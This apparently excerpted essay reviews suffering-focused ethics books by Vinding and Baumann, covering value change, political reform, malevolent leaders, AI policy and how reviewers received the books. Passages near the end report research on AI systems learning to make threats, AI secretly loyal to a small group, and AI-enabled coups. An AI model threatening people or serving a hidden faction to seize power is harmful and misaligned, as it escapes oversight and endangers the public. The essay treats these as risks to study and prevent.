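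In 2017 Baumann thought strong opposition unlikely, noting that nobody had founded a movement against antispeciesism. But such a movement could have drawn on existing hostility to vegans. Vinding cites an American study in which people rated vegans more negatively, on average, than atheists or homosexuals, and some vegans said that friends and relatives had cut off contact with them. Italy, Florida and Alabama have since banned the sale of meat grown from cells, largely with the support of politicians who wanted to protect livestock farming. Most of these politicians were not attacking the idea that animals matter, but the bans suggest that advocates who threaten an industry can expect strong opposition even if hardly anyone disputes their philosophy.

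A different approach would be to reduce hostility directly. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if it is easier to harm beings than to help them, hatred and disgust may matter more than affection. Advocates would then do better to keep people from coming to despise artificial minds than to make people love them. This seems especially relevant to deliberate cruelty, which a few hateful people could inflict even if everyone else were kind.

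### Is it fair to promote one's own values?

The researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that people should often refrain from spreading their values, because other groups will respond by spreading opposing ones and the efforts will cancel out. Both sides would waste their money, like the Republican and the Democrat in Ord's example.

Vinding answers that this reduces people to the moral values they currently hold, when most people also want to hear good arguments and make up their own minds. He quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote that silencing an opinion robs even those who disagree with it, since they lose either the truth or a clearer understanding of why they are right. On this view, withholding a strong argument out of politeness is the uncooperative choice. Vinding adds that moral arguments helped end legal slavery, and that few people would call that change arbitrary.

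He also points out that advocates can increase concern for suffering without opposing anyone's values. Nearly every culture admires compassion, and helping people act on their own ideals serves their preferences. A classical utilitarian may also decide to work on suffering after learning that it is easier to cause than happiness.

Mill's argument is a good defence of writing a book like Vinding's, but a weaker defence of spending millions to make one view win. A classical utilitarian might enjoy debating whether happy lives have value and still object to a campaign that taught schoolchildren that such lives have none. Baumann distinguishes the part of advocacy that helps people reflect, by giving arguments for both sides, from the part that simply promotes a view, and he finds only the second part problematic for cooperation. He thinks even that part usually does more good than harm, because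 altruists' values are almost never exact opposites. Nobody, for instance, wants to minimise total welfare.

### Do changed values last?

Advocates could persuade millions of people and still have no effect on the far future if later generations return to the old values. Baumann compares this possibility to an ecosystem that recovers its balance after a disturbance. He replies that advocates contributed to the rise of democracy, feminism and anti-racism, and that this rise counts against the idea that values always return to where they started.

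These changes have lasted for decades or centuries, with interruptions. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. In 1981, Mauritania became the last country to abolish slavery. The eventual result is encouraging, but campaigners in 1795 would have been wrong to think their victory was secure. In *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, Vinding uses Germany to show how far a society can regress. He suspects that earlier Germans would have thought it very unlikely that their country would commit atrocities on the scale it later did.

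It is also hard to know how much of the progress advocates caused. Industrialisation might have ended slavery by making slaves less useful, in which case the abolitionists changed little. Baumann thinks that technology and values influence each other. Vinding adds that inventors have often made the same discovery independently at almost the same time, whereas religions differ greatly in their values. He also finds it unclear whether communist revolutions would have happened without Karl Marx. This is a reason to think that individuals can change values more than they can change technology. But such changes may not last; the Soviet Union, for example, existed for less than 70 years.

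Ideas can far outlast states. The Buddhist monk Shantideva, who lived from about 685 to 763, wrote a guide to compassion for all sentient beings that people still read, but it did not prevent factory farming. We also remember Shantideva because his book survived, and Baumann concedes that most positions people advocated in the past are now irrelevant.

Small differences in how well values persist have large effects over long periods. The table shows how much of an initial change would remain if a fixed proportion passed from each generation to the next, assuming four generations per century.

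| Passed on by each generation | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 1.5% | practically nothing |
| 99% | 96% | 67% | 1.8% |
| 101% | 104% | 149% | 54 times the original change |

The last row represents Baumann's suggestion that the effect may grow as new advocates recruit others, though he says it is not obvious whether it would grow or shrink. We cannot settle this from history, because we would have to compare our world with one in which the abolitionists had stayed silent, and even then we would have only about two centuries of results.

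Values might not need to persist for so long if something fixed them permanently, such as a world government that could never lose power. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of this happening a century from now, and each generation passes on 90 per cent of a change in values. About two-thirds of the change would remain by then, so on average 6.6 per cent of it would become permanent. That could justify much advocacy if billions of years depended on it. But if nothing will fix values for a thousand years, today's advocates have less reason to hurry, and Baumann acknowledges that they might do better to gather information and leave campaigning to their successors.

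He also responds to people who expect values to drift back. The advocates' recruits could do important work in their lifetimes, such as helping to make advanced AI safer, even if their grandchildren cared no more about suffering than people do now. The benefit would then have to last through the laws the recruits passed or the machines they helped to design.

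## Which political reforms and technology policies do the books recommend?

Baumann distrusts detailed predictions, so he looks for risk factors, conditions that make many different bad outcomes more likely or more severe. Similarly, a doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking without knowing whether she would otherwise get lung cancer, heart disease or a stroke, because quitting makes all of them less likely.

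### Risk factors instead of predictions

Baumann's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019) lists four: advanced technology, too little effort at prevention, weak security and law enforcement, and polarisation between groups whose values differ widely. In 2020 he added malevolent people in power.

Technology is on the list because some technologies raise the stakes. Others might lower them, and Baumann told the Future of Life Institute that contraceptives might do so by limiting the population. Settling space could raise the stakes most, but in the institute's *Tobias Baumann on Space Colonization and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, he said that a few outposts or an asteroid mine would hardly matter. He was fairly sceptical about large-scale settlement, arguing that Mars is a barren wasteland and that people who want a refuge from nuclear war could build a bunker in Antarctica.

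The other factors affect what people do with their technology. A civilisation might be able to create billions of suffering minds but never do so, because people saw the danger early and prepared for it. Preparations can fail if nobody enforces them. For example, a law against torturing artificial minds would achieve little if anyone could run such minds on a private computer that no inspector saw. Polarisation makes it harder to agree on such a law, and makes hostile groups more likely to threaten one another. A malevolent ruler might want the suffering for its own sake.

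Baumann expects combinations of these factors to be especially dangerous. Suppose the expected suffering from cruel rulers depends on how many minds they could create, how likely they are to take power, and how likely it is that nobody stops them. If these three quantities multiply, halving any one halves the expected suffering, and halving all three removes seven-eighths of it. If three equal factors added up instead, halving one would remove only a sixth. When factors multiply, people can make a powerful technology much less dangerous without slowing it down, by working on whichever of the other factors is easiest to change.

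Baumann bases his list on general reasoning and on smaller catastrophes such as wars and factory farming, because he has nothing like the decades of data on smokers and non-smokers that showed smoking is dangerous. Readers can use the list to decide which reforms to examine, but not to estimate how much a given reform would reduce the risk.

### Which political reforms does Baumann favour?

In a 2020 essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Baumann described several weaknesses of democracies. Polarisation makes fair compromises harder and weakens trust in public institutions. Governments make poor decisions because of incompetence or bad incentives, and they tend to neglect future generations. He noted, however, that hostility between supporters of rival parties had grown in the United States but not in some other countries.

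Baumann was more worried that existing democracies might collapse. Past totalitarian regimes were local and temporary, but a future one might control the whole world and never lose power. Such a regime could outlast any one dictator. He compared it to feudalism in the Middle Ages, when the structure of power stayed much the same as kings came and went.

Baumann adds that totalitarian regimes, though terrible if permanent, are not necessarily a large s-risk. A dictator might oppress ten billion people on Earth without ever causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Extremist ideologies that worsen conflict may be the greater danger, and they can flourish even without a dictator. He also accepts that a more effective government could do more harm if its citizens don't care about all sentient beings, for example by building factory farms faster. Political reform therefore cannot replace efforts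 to change values.

His list of promising reforms includes public institutions that represent future generations, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He also wants to reduce polarisation. He warns against concentrating on reforms that are easy to picture, such as new voting rules, because political culture may matter just as much. Most people in democracies now accept that nobody may use violence against opponents, but there is no comparable norm of interpreting opponents charitably or checking facts before making a claim.

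Baumann had good reason to be cautious about voting rules, because people who want to reduce polarisation could spend years campaigning for the wrong reform. The best-known proposal among effective altruists is approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. In *Electoral Methods and Political Polarization*, Barbaro finds little support for the hope that it would hinder polarisation. He agrees that the common rule, under which the candidate with the most votes wins, tends to encourage divisive issues. But he finds better results for other methods, such as the Borda count, in which voters rank the candidates and higher ranks earn more points.

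Existing parties also have little reason to change the rules that brought them to power. Baumann points out that people in Britain have argued about voting reform for centuries, yet voters still elect the House of Commons by the old method. He concludes that political reform should be a top priority only if someone finds proposals that are achievable and very likely to help.

### Are parliamentary systems more stable?

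Rozas reports that *Avoiding the Worst* proposes gradually replacing presidential systems with parliamentary ones, because this might make conflict and instability less likely. In a presidential system, voters elect the head of government separately from the legislature, usually for a fixed term. In a parliamentary system, the government needs the legislature's support to stay in power.

The political scientist Juan Linz made the classic argument for parliamentary government in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990). A president and a legislature can each claim to speak for the people, so when they disagree, neither has to give way. A fixed term also makes it hard to remove a president who has lost public support, and some countries have ended such deadlocks with a coup. In a parliamentary system, the legislature can replace a failed prime minister within days.

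Presidential democracies have tended to fail sooner than parliamentary ones, which seems to support Linz, but the presidential system may not be the cause. Adam Przeworski and colleagues studied democracies between 1950 and 1990 and estimated that a presidential one could expect to last about 20 years and a parliamentary one more than 70. José Antonio Cheibub argued in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007) that a history of military rule explains the difference. Countries that had recently been under military rule were more likely to adopt presidential systems, and democracy was fragile in those countries whatever constitution they chose. If he is right, a country that replaced its president with a prime minister would still have the military and the history that made its democracy weak.

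A further difficulty is that parliaments may struggle most with the kind of polarisation that Baumann considers dangerous, in which groups come to hate each other. In *Polarisation as a challenge to parliamentary governance*, Carroll and Bäck (2026) distinguish disagreement about policy from hostility towards people on the other side. Parliamentary systems can settle disagreements about policy. For example, parties that want different tax rates can form a coalition and agree on a rate in between. But hostility makes it harder to form governments and keep them together, even when the parties could agree on policy.

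Parliamentary systems also make power depend less on one person, an advantage that matters more for s-risks. Some political scientists think countries can gain this advantage while keeping the separation of powers of presidential systems. *Comments on semi-parliamentarism* (Tsebelis 2023) discusses Steffen Ganghof's argument that Australia already does so. Australians elect two chambers by different methods. The government needs the confidence of only one, but the other can still block its laws.

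But no constitution can rule out dictatorship. Benito Mussolini became prime minister of a parliamentary state in 1922 and was a dictator within a few years.

An essay in TIME argues that the United States should become a parliamentary democracy with several parties. It says that under the present system, voters who see the other side's candidate as a threat to their existence will support their own candidate, however bad. This is a plausible account of how a dangerous person could win. But a constitutional amendment needs approval from three-quarters of the states, so the reform does badly on Baumann's test of whether it is achievable. Reformers would have a better chance in a country that is already writing a new constitution.

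### Vinding's two steps

Baumann recommends *Reasoned Politics* to readers who want more detail on political reform. In it, Vinding focuses more on how people argue about politics than on how countries elect their governments. He complains that people constantly confuse questions about values with questions about facts. For example, two people who disagree about prison sentences may quote crime figures, but no figure could settle their disagreement if one wants fewer victims and the other wants criminals to get what they deserve.

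Vinding recommends a two-step ideal in which people settle their values first and then look at the evidence on policy. In the first step, they should defend their values with arguments and consider the best arguments against them. The second step is short for someone who believes taxation is always wrong, because that belief already rules out any tax, while someone who wants to reduce suffering has to learn a great deal about a tax's likely effects.

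Following Karl Popper, he argues that people should remain open to correction at both steps, since nobody has heard every argument or seen all the evidence. He doesn't expect every voter to become an expert. Philosophers and scientists can inform the public, especially if people listen to experts with opposing biases. He asks more of politicians, who should clearly state and defend their values somewhere and show why the evidence supports their policies, though they needn't repeat this in every debate.

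Vinding spends the rest of the book applying his method to the value of reducing suffering. Because nobody can add up all the suffering a law will cause or prevent, he looks for proxies, which are more practical aims that tend to go along with less suffering. He calls his answers on particular policies tentative and hopes others will improve them.

One objection is that much political behaviour is about showing loyalty to a team, and that expecting everyone to examine their values may be as unrealistic as expecting everyone to study advanced mathematics. Vinding replies that reading and writing don't come naturally either, and that near-universal literacy once seemed even less realistic. He adds that many people listen to hours of serious discussion on podcasts, so they may want better politics than they get.

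The comparison with reading overlooks how much the individual benefits. Learning to read helps a child for the rest of her life, whereas a voter who spends a month studying tax policy has almost no effect on the election and may annoy his friends by changing his mind. Vinding sees part of this problem. He says that making individuals aware of their biases probably won't help much, and that groups need norms of respecting people who admit mistakes. Scientists already have such norms, although they don't always follow them. It is much harder to see how the norms would spread to a party that wins elections by rewarding loyalty.

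The two steps are also easy to fake. A politician can choose a policy to please donors and then find a noble value and a few favourable studies to justify it. Still, critics can hold politicians to the values they state publicly. If a politician says she wants to reduce suffering, they can ask why she voted against a cheap rule that would have spared millions of animals pain. Even honest people may disagree after the first step, so Vinding's method can make a compromise clearer but cannot remove the need for one.

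### How could people keep cruel leaders out of power?

Open argument gives little protection against a skilled liar. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann examined leaders with unusually high levels of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own gain, narcissists overestimate their own importance, psychopaths lack empathy and guilt, and sadists enjoy hurting others. Most people show a little of some of these traits. Althaus and Baumann are concerned about the few who would kill old friends to stay in power or would enjoy watching torture.

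They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were such people. Hitler, for example, ordered a film of the slow hanging of men who had plotted against him, and watched it repeatedly. The three dictators were responsible for some of the worst atrocities in history. But cruel leaders may come to power mainly in countries that are already unstable or dominated by an extreme ideology, in which case someone else might have done much the same. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm.

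Althaus and Baumann answer that personality still seems to matter, because some people who rose to power in autocracies ruled fairly well, including Mikhail Gorbachev and King Juan Carlos of Spain. They also cite a study in which American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. This evidence is reason to take the idea seriously, but it covers too few leaders to settle the question. They themselves call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to the broader political dangers they list "fairly weak".

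Their long-term fear is that a tyrant with advanced AI might gain control of the whole world and, if minds could be copied onto computers, never die. Nobody would be left to stop him from acting on any sadistic wishes he had.

Their main proposal is to develop tests for malevolence that people cannot cheat. A clever psychopath can lie on a questionnaire and may have charmed the colleagues who would be asked about him. Brain scans might be harder to cheat, for instance if they could detect pleasure at seeing someone in pain. But researchers have mostly studied psychopaths in prison, and the most dangerous people may have enough self-control to stay out of it. A common checklist also rates impulsive people as more psychopathic, which would make a patient, calculating tyrant look safer than he is.

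Any test would also make mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates for high office are highly malevolent, and that a test classifies 95 per cent of people in each group correctly. It would catch nine or ten of the malevolent candidates but also flag about 50 others, so roughly five out of six people who failed would not be malevolent. That might be acceptable for a post that many people could fill well, but it would be unacceptable for an ordinary job. Althaus and Baumann compare the test to the intrusive checks that governments already make before giving someone access to top secrets.

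They also warn that a government could misuse the test by declaring its opponents psychopaths. This may be the more serious problem, because the test is most needed where a would-be dictator is gaining influence, and he might choose the people who run it. A trustworthy test would work best in countries that already have independent courts and a free press, but those countries need it less.

Althaus and Baumann also consider political measures. They think stable democracies probably produce better leaders than revolutions do, and that having more women in power might help because Dark Tetrad traits are more common in men. If a country chose its leaders by lottery, malevolent people would be no more common among them than in the general population. But they admit that much of this work is old, since people invented the separation of powers largely to keep any one person from having too much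 power.

Future technologies could create new opportunities for screening. It would matter a great deal whose judgements engineers use if they train powerful AI systems on those of a few people, and whose brains are copied onto a computer first. Althaus and Baumann also discuss selecting against psychopathy and sadism if parents ever use genetic technology to have more intelligent children, but they call for extreme caution because of the possible side effects.

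### What does Baumann recommend for AI?

According to Rozas, Baumann argues in *Avoiding the Worst* that people cannot realistically halt technological progress. If one company stopped developing AI, its competitors could continue, and a country that banned the research would have to trust its rivals to do the same. Baumann therefore wants to keep technology from advancing faster than moral concern and safety research.

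This resembles differential technological development, an idea that Bostrom named in 2002. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) explains it as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities. It initially kept the model from the public but let important organisations use it to strengthen their defences.

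Baumann considers some of the most useful work to be in AI safety, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. But this is not enough to prevent s-risks, because a system that obeyed its owner perfectly would do so even if the owner were a sadist. He has therefore written about worst-case AI safety, which tries to prevent the failures that would cause the most suffering, even if other things go wrong.

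If an AI system cared about people, a blackmailer could threaten to torture them unless the system gave in. Baumann suggested giving the system an additional "surrogate" goal, such as preventing the existence of some meaningless object, and making it care about this as much as about what its owners really value. The blackmailer could then threaten to create the object instead, and nobody would suffer if he carried out the threat. The idea works only if he believes that the system cares about the object and has no reason of his own to prefer torture. The system must also not give in more easily than before, or the surrogate goal would invite more threats.

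A system might also learn to make threats itself. Althaus and Baumann point out that psychopathy and sadism may have evolved because they sometimes helped our ancestors, so similar traits could arise when artificial agents compete with one another. They recommend training environments that reward cooperation and honesty.

Artificial sentience poses a different problem, because people might build machines that suffer and not realise it. Baumann told the Future of Life Institute that such machines are probably possible in principle but, like cities under the sea, may never be built. He favours taking precautions while the question is open. He distrusts intuitions about which machines can feel, because people would probably care more about a program in a cute robot than about the same program on a server.

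He also worries about false alarms. If advocates keep announcing that some system is suffering and turn out to be wrong, AI researchers may stop listening before a sentient system appears. This concerns him more than the resources people would waste on machines that feel nothing. Advocates should therefore say how uncertain they are and ask first for protections that require little sacrifice. For example, a company could avoid giving a system strong negative signals when other training methods work equally well.

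Baumann fears arms races because they combine several of his risk factors. Rivals who expect to lose if they slow down have a reason to skip safety tests, and they are even less likely to ask whether their machines can suffer. The race makes the two sides more hostile, while the technology gives them better ways to carry out threats. According to Rozas, Baumann also worries that such instability could put powerful technology in the hands of malevolent people.

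### How have these recommendations aged?

Baumann's book appeared in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 he thought the language models of the time were probably not sentient. He also thought AI systems were "rather unlikely" to become sentient in the next 20 or 30 years, provided progress did not become too rapid. AI has since advanced very quickly, so this forecast no longer tells us much. In *Digital Minds*, an introductory guide updated in May 2026, Parrack reports that most experts in a survey gave at least a 50% chance that AI systems with subjective experience could emerge by 2050.

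This makes Baumann's call for precautions much more urgent than his own timetable did, because if the experts are right, people may have to decide within 25 years how to treat machines that can feel. None of this shows that any machine can feel, and Parrack says neither cognitive science nor philosophy can yet settle the question for present systems.

The subject has also become a small research field. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin argue that conscious machines could greatly affect how well the future goes, and set out questions for researchers. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* lists policies that AI companies could adopt, such as letting a model leave an interaction and keeping the files of retired models. It distinguishes work that helps AI systems soon from work that improves the distant future. Rigorous tests of AI welfare seem clearly useful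 for the first and less clearly so for the second. Someone who shares Baumann's aims would have to show that an early policy will still affect how people treat machines centuries from now.

Baumann's claim that nobody can halt progress has become more controversial. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Nate Soares argued that the United States, China and other countries should jointly stop the development of superintelligent AI, which he thinks could kill everyone. Baumann's argument works well against stopping alone, but Soares wants the main rivals to stop together. The history of biological weapons gives some support to both views. Most countries agreed to ban them in the 1970s, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly went on making them.

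In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding says that even if a pause would be good and campaigners could bring it about, they might do more good by putting the same effort into worst-case AI safety or into persuading people to give reducing suffering more priority. For someone who wants to prevent s-risks, a pause is useful mainly if people use the extra time to become more careful or compassionate, because ten more years of development by equally indifferent people would only postpone the problem.

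Baumann's fear of arms races seems better founded now. *Keep The Future Human* warns that advanced AI could lead countries to build up autonomous weapons, cyberweapons and military command systems very quickly. Such a race would increase the value of an agreement to stop, but it would also make one harder to reach, because each side would have more to lose if the other cheated.

The greatest change concerns malevolent leaders. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and some have fallen when those people refused. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power with fewer helpers. The group might control systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks, or build systems secretly loyal to it.

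They want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups so that no one group has an advantage. They also want governments to supervise these companies more closely and buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. None of these measures requires anyone to measure a leader's personality, so they would restrain a malevolent person whom every test had missed, as well as an ordinary politician who came to enjoy power too much.

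Sharing the best systems more widely would also let more people misuse them. That may be worth the risk if the main danger is a single dictator, since several groups with similar systems could resist one that tried to take over, but it would not be if a small group of sadists could use them to secretly create suffering minds. People who share Baumann's concerns would probably want several organisations to have access, with enough security to stop outsiders from copying the software and running it in private.

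## How did reviewers inside and outside effective altruism receive the books?

Most public reviewers of these books were effective altruists or already cared a great deal about suffering. They usually praised the authors for taking on a neglected subject, and some said *Suffering-Focused Ethics* had changed their minds. They criticised Vinding's way of arguing far more than Baumann's. Outside the movement, one philosophy journal published a favourable review of *Avoiding the Worst*, but major newspapers and leading ethics journals appear to have ignored both books.

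### Was Vinding fair to his opponents?

Vinding announced his book on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in *New book — “Suffering-Focused Ethics”* (2020). He was puzzled that effective altruists talked so much more about causes than about values, and in the discussion he asked for arguments against his view. The fullest response was a short review of Part I. The reviewer claimed no expertise but had read essays by Tomasik and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

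The reviewer admired the number of arguments Vinding had collected but thought the book was heavily biased, writing, "I felt that I was being persuaded, not explained to." The reviewer thought Vinding made no major concessions and could retreat to a less demanding view whenever an argument ran into trouble. The reviewer also complained that the chapter on objections gave each one a couple of sentences and consisted mostly of replies.

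Vinding asked for an example of where he had retreated to a milder view to defend his own, and the reviewer found none and withdrew the complaint. Vinding explained that he describes milder views, such as Mayerfeld's, only to show readers what else they could believe. The reviewer's original impression is understandable, because anyone who rejects Vinding's strongest view soon meets a weaker one with similar practical advice. Including these weaker views helps him reach people with different values, but makes it hard to say what would count against the book as a whole.

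The complaint about the chapter on objections is mostly accurate. Vinding answers 20 objections and states 17 of them in one or two sentences, though the longest take five or six. One sentence is enough to say that a paradise is surely better than nothing, but a classical utilitarian would want several pages to explain why. Vinding replied that he had spent a lot of time looking for good counterarguments, and that it would be dishonest to pretend he had found a persuasive case for accepting extreme suffering in order to create good things. But he could have explained why thoughtful people disagree with him without being persuaded himself, especially since he used to be a classical utilitarian.

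Part I still left the reviewer somewhat more convinced that extreme suffering is very bad and hard to outweigh, though not that it is impossible to outweigh. The reviewer had also worried that people who focus on suffering could not easily cooperate with people who want more happy lives, but now thought the two groups could overcome their differences. In a later comment, the reviewer gave some weight to humanity's flourishing even if reaching it caused extreme suffering. Vinding, who the reviewer thought had neglected the opposing case, replied that he saw little engagement with the arguments in his third and fourth chapters.

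Other people in the discussion were more welcoming. One did not hold suffering-focused views but thought they could be crucial to "most big decisions". Another agreed with Vinding but wondered whether this was due to bias, having been saddened by stories about suffering strangers but little affected by stories about very happy ones. A third found the subject depressing and asked how to cope with it. Vinding suggested cultivating compassion (wishing for others to be free from suffering) more than empathy (feeling their pain oneself).

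### A critic who agreed with him

In 2021, another reader entered a much longer review in an online book review contest. This reviewer already shared most of Vinding's views. They found the first part of the book rather dry and preferred the second, especially its seldom-heard case against settling space. But they thought several arguments were weak, including the one for moral realism, and did not find Vinding persuasive overall. They still described him as one of the few people leading work on suffering-focused ethics and said his positions deserved serious consideration.

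This reviewer's criticism is more credible because the reviewer liked the conclusions and so had less reason to look for faults in the argument. The reviewer also defended Vinding against the complaint that he quotes philosophers without giving their reasons. If his first three chapters are a reference collection of what earlier thinkers believed, he doesn't need to prove each belief, although he could have made that purpose clearer.

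By December 2021, after Vinding sent comments, the reviewer had deleted many paragraphs on moral realism, having decided that they misrepresented him, and had softened two objections about utopia. The revised review is therefore not completely independent of Vinding. But the reviewer still had a low opinion of his persuasiveness, so the comments seem to have corrected misunderstandings without making the verdict more favorable.

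### What did other readers like and dislike?

By early 2026, 122 people had rated Vinding's book on Goodreads, giving it an average of 4.3 stars out of five. Only six gave it one or two stars. The ratings are weak evidence of how most people would react, because few would start a 300-page book on suffering without some sympathy for the subject. Of the 27 who wrote reviews, one disclosed knowing Vinding personally, and another had received a free copy.

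One Goodreads review repeats praise from a forum comment almost word for word, calling the book very important and exceptionally well researched. The forum commenter also said that the first three chapters were "a little weak/long", partly because quotations from philosophers did not seem like evidence to someone with a background in empirical science, but the Goodreads review leaves this out.

Readers who changed their minds are more informative than the average rating. Sam Chapman, a former classical utilitarian, found many of Vinding's arguments very convincing. Daniel Hageman had also long been a classical utilitarian, though earlier work by Vinding and Tomasik had already weakened his views. He still had questions about moral realism and lexical priority, but considered the book one of the most important works in practical ethics.

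By contrast, a reader called Jonathan had thought that suffering should be a high priority, but he doubted the whole approach after reading the book. He pointed out that Jesus accepted torture and that the Buddhist monk Thích Quảng Đức set himself on fire in 1963. He took these examples to show that people in very different cultures put some goals above avoiding extreme suffering. However, both men chose to suffer, so their examples do not show that it is acceptable to make others suffer. Vinding's principle also would not cover a monk who consented to his suffering until the end.

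Jonathan then asked whether it would be acceptable to send people to war if they could not suffer. Most of us would say no, and that is a good objection to the view that only suffering matters. Vinding can agree that other things matter too, because he claims only that extreme suffering matters most.

Readers also disagreed about Vinding's graphic descriptions of torture and other horrors. Jacob Williams thought they probably made the fourth chapter the most effective in the book, and the contest reviewer considered them the best support for the principle of sympathy, even though they appeal to emotion. Boone Ayala, who already believed that extreme suffering should take priority, would have preferred them in the footnotes. Anthony DiGiovanni, who later joined the Center on Long-Term Risk, liked the book but doubted that the descriptions contributed to the philosophical argument. He noted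 that a classical utilitarian could agree that the worst pains are worse than the greatest pleasures are good.

DiGiovanni is right that no description of torture can show that nothing outweighs it. The descriptions can still correct readers who underestimate how bad suffering gets, as Vinding thinks most of us do. But he offers no equally vivid account of great happiness, so a reader who has just finished the chapter may not be able to compare the two well.

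Several readers wanted more practical advice. Williams found the second part "frustratingly abstract" because, apart from promoting animal welfare, Vinding mainly recommends persuading more people to care and doing more research. Ayala doubted that anyone could usefully study suffering in general, since it has so many causes, and suggested choosing a field such as medicine or animal welfare instead. Ayala's advice is sensible for relieving existing suffering but less helpful for preventing s-risks, where researchers first have to find out which causes to work on.

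### The welcome for *Avoiding the Worst*

Baumann's announcement of his book reached 296 points on the Effective Altruism Forum. Established members' votes count for more there, so the score is not a count of voters. Nearly all the comments came within ten days, many from people who had only just heard of the book. Commenters congratulated Baumann, asked for other file formats and said they were looking forward to reading it. Denise Melchin was especially keen on the third part because she had long wanted to learn about the practical implications of s-risks. Kat Woods had started the book and was "loving it".

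One commenter asked what a reader who already knew the field would learn. Another recommended most of the chapters and found the ones on politics and long-term impact, and the later part of the chapter on worst-case outcomes, especially new. Baumann agreed that these parts were especially new. His earlier essays had already covered much of the rest, so the book was most useful to newcomers who wanted all the ideas in one place.

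Volunteers quickly helped spread Baumann's book. Woods said she knew many people who only listened to books, and Aaron Bergman prepared a clean copy of the text for a computer voice to read. He posted the first recording eight days after Baumann's announcement and soon put the book on YouTube and the main podcast services. In April 2023, Baumann replaced the recording with a professional narration by Adrian Nelson. Teo Ajantaival, who writes for the Center for Reducing Suffering, thought the calm narration might suit people who would find reading about s-risks distressing.

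David Mears offered to start a reading group in London and heard privately from two interested people. Tom D. also advertised a discussion of Baumann's book and suggested podcasts and ten-minute essays for anyone without time to read it, so some attendees may have discussed his ideas without having read the book.

Nobody in the thread disputed the book's main argument, or asked whether s-risks have at least a one in a thousand chance or whether preventing extinction should come first. The closest thing to a debate was about a comic strip featuring sadistic robots. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller could not see why robots would torture anyone, and preferred a novel by Iain M. Banks in which a society creates digital hells to frighten the living into good behaviour. Woods suggested that a dictator might use robots to punish people, but she thought suffering was more likely to arise as a by-product.

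The friendly response is good evidence that effective altruists considered s-risks a respectable subject, but very weak evidence that Baumann's arguments are sound. His book received less criticism than Vinding's partly because people had had little time to read it. He also wrote it for readers who already cared about the long-term future and all sentient beings, so they had less reason to object to his starting point.

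### A journal review and three podcasts

In 2023, Rozas published a six-page review of *Avoiding the Worst* in *Eidos*, a philosophy journal of the Universidad del Norte in Colombia. He called the book "groundbreaking" and its treatment of the subject "very thorough and insightful", and said he agreed with Baumann most of the time. His reservations concerned the definition of s-risks and the problem of fanaticism.

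Rozas calls these "minor points", which seems too generous. If Baumann's definition is wrong, readers may concentrate on the wrong futures, and if his argument is fanatical, it may support absurd conclusions. Rozas probably thinks they are minor because he believes people should work to reduce s-risks whichever side is right. A philosopher who doubted that would have written a much less friendly review.

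Rozas had no obvious connection to the Center for Reducing Suffering, but he worked at the University of Santiago de Compostela, in a department with an unusual interest in the suffering of animals. Oscar Horta, who had endorsed Baumann's book, also teaches philosophy there. The criticisms in Rozas's journal review suggest that he reached his own conclusions.

Baumann also discussed the book on podcasts. The host of Sentientism, who promotes "compassion for all sentient beings", was a natural ally and added the book to his Goodreads group's shelf. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its work on existential risk, interviewed Baumann in two parts. In On What Matters' *Tobias Baumann on S-Risks and Avoiding the Worst for Humanity*, he discussed whether people should aim to minimise pain or maximise flourishing. These interviews brought his ideas to people who would not have read the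 book, but the hosts mainly helped him explain them rather than judging whether he was right.

### Who endorsed the books?

The endorsements are much more enthusiastic than the reviews. Jamie Mayerfeld wrote that *Suffering-Focused Ethics* "could be the most important book you will ever read". He particularly praised Vinding's discussion of biases, which the forum reviewer found least balanced. Publishers and authors choose which endorsements to print, so we should expect praise. The endorsements are more useful as evidence of who was willing to support the books.

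For *The Tango of Ethics*, the endorsements come from Leighton's announcement, *New book* (2023).

| Endorser | Book | Position | Connection to the author or his ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Metzinger | *Suffering-Focused Ethics* | Philosopher at the University of Mainz | Vinding uses his pilot study and his idea of existence bias |
| Jamie Mayerfeld | *Suffering-Focused Ethics* | Political scientist at the University of Washington | Vinding adopts his definition of suffering |
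| David Pearce | Both main books | Author of *The Hedonistic Imperative* | Vinding devotes a chapter to his proposal to abolish suffering |
| Jonathan Leighton | *Suffering-Focused Ethics* | Founder of the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering | He is Vinding's friend |
| Oscar Horta | *Avoiding the Worst* | Co-founder of the charity Animal Ethics | Vinding recommends the charity's website |
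| Magnus Vinding | *The Tango of Ethics* | Co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering | Leighton had endorsed his book |
| Roger Crisp | *The Tango of Ethics* | Professor of moral philosophy at Oxford | None is obvious |
| Roman Yampolskiy | *The Tango of Ethics* | Computer scientist at the University of Louisville | None is obvious |

None of this is improper, because experts on a small subject usually know one another's work. Metzinger and Mayerfeld were also established academics with little to gain from praising a self-published book. But everyone who endorsed the two main books had already argued that suffering deserves much more attention. None was a well-known defender of classical utilitarianism who thought Vinding had made a strong case for the opposing view.

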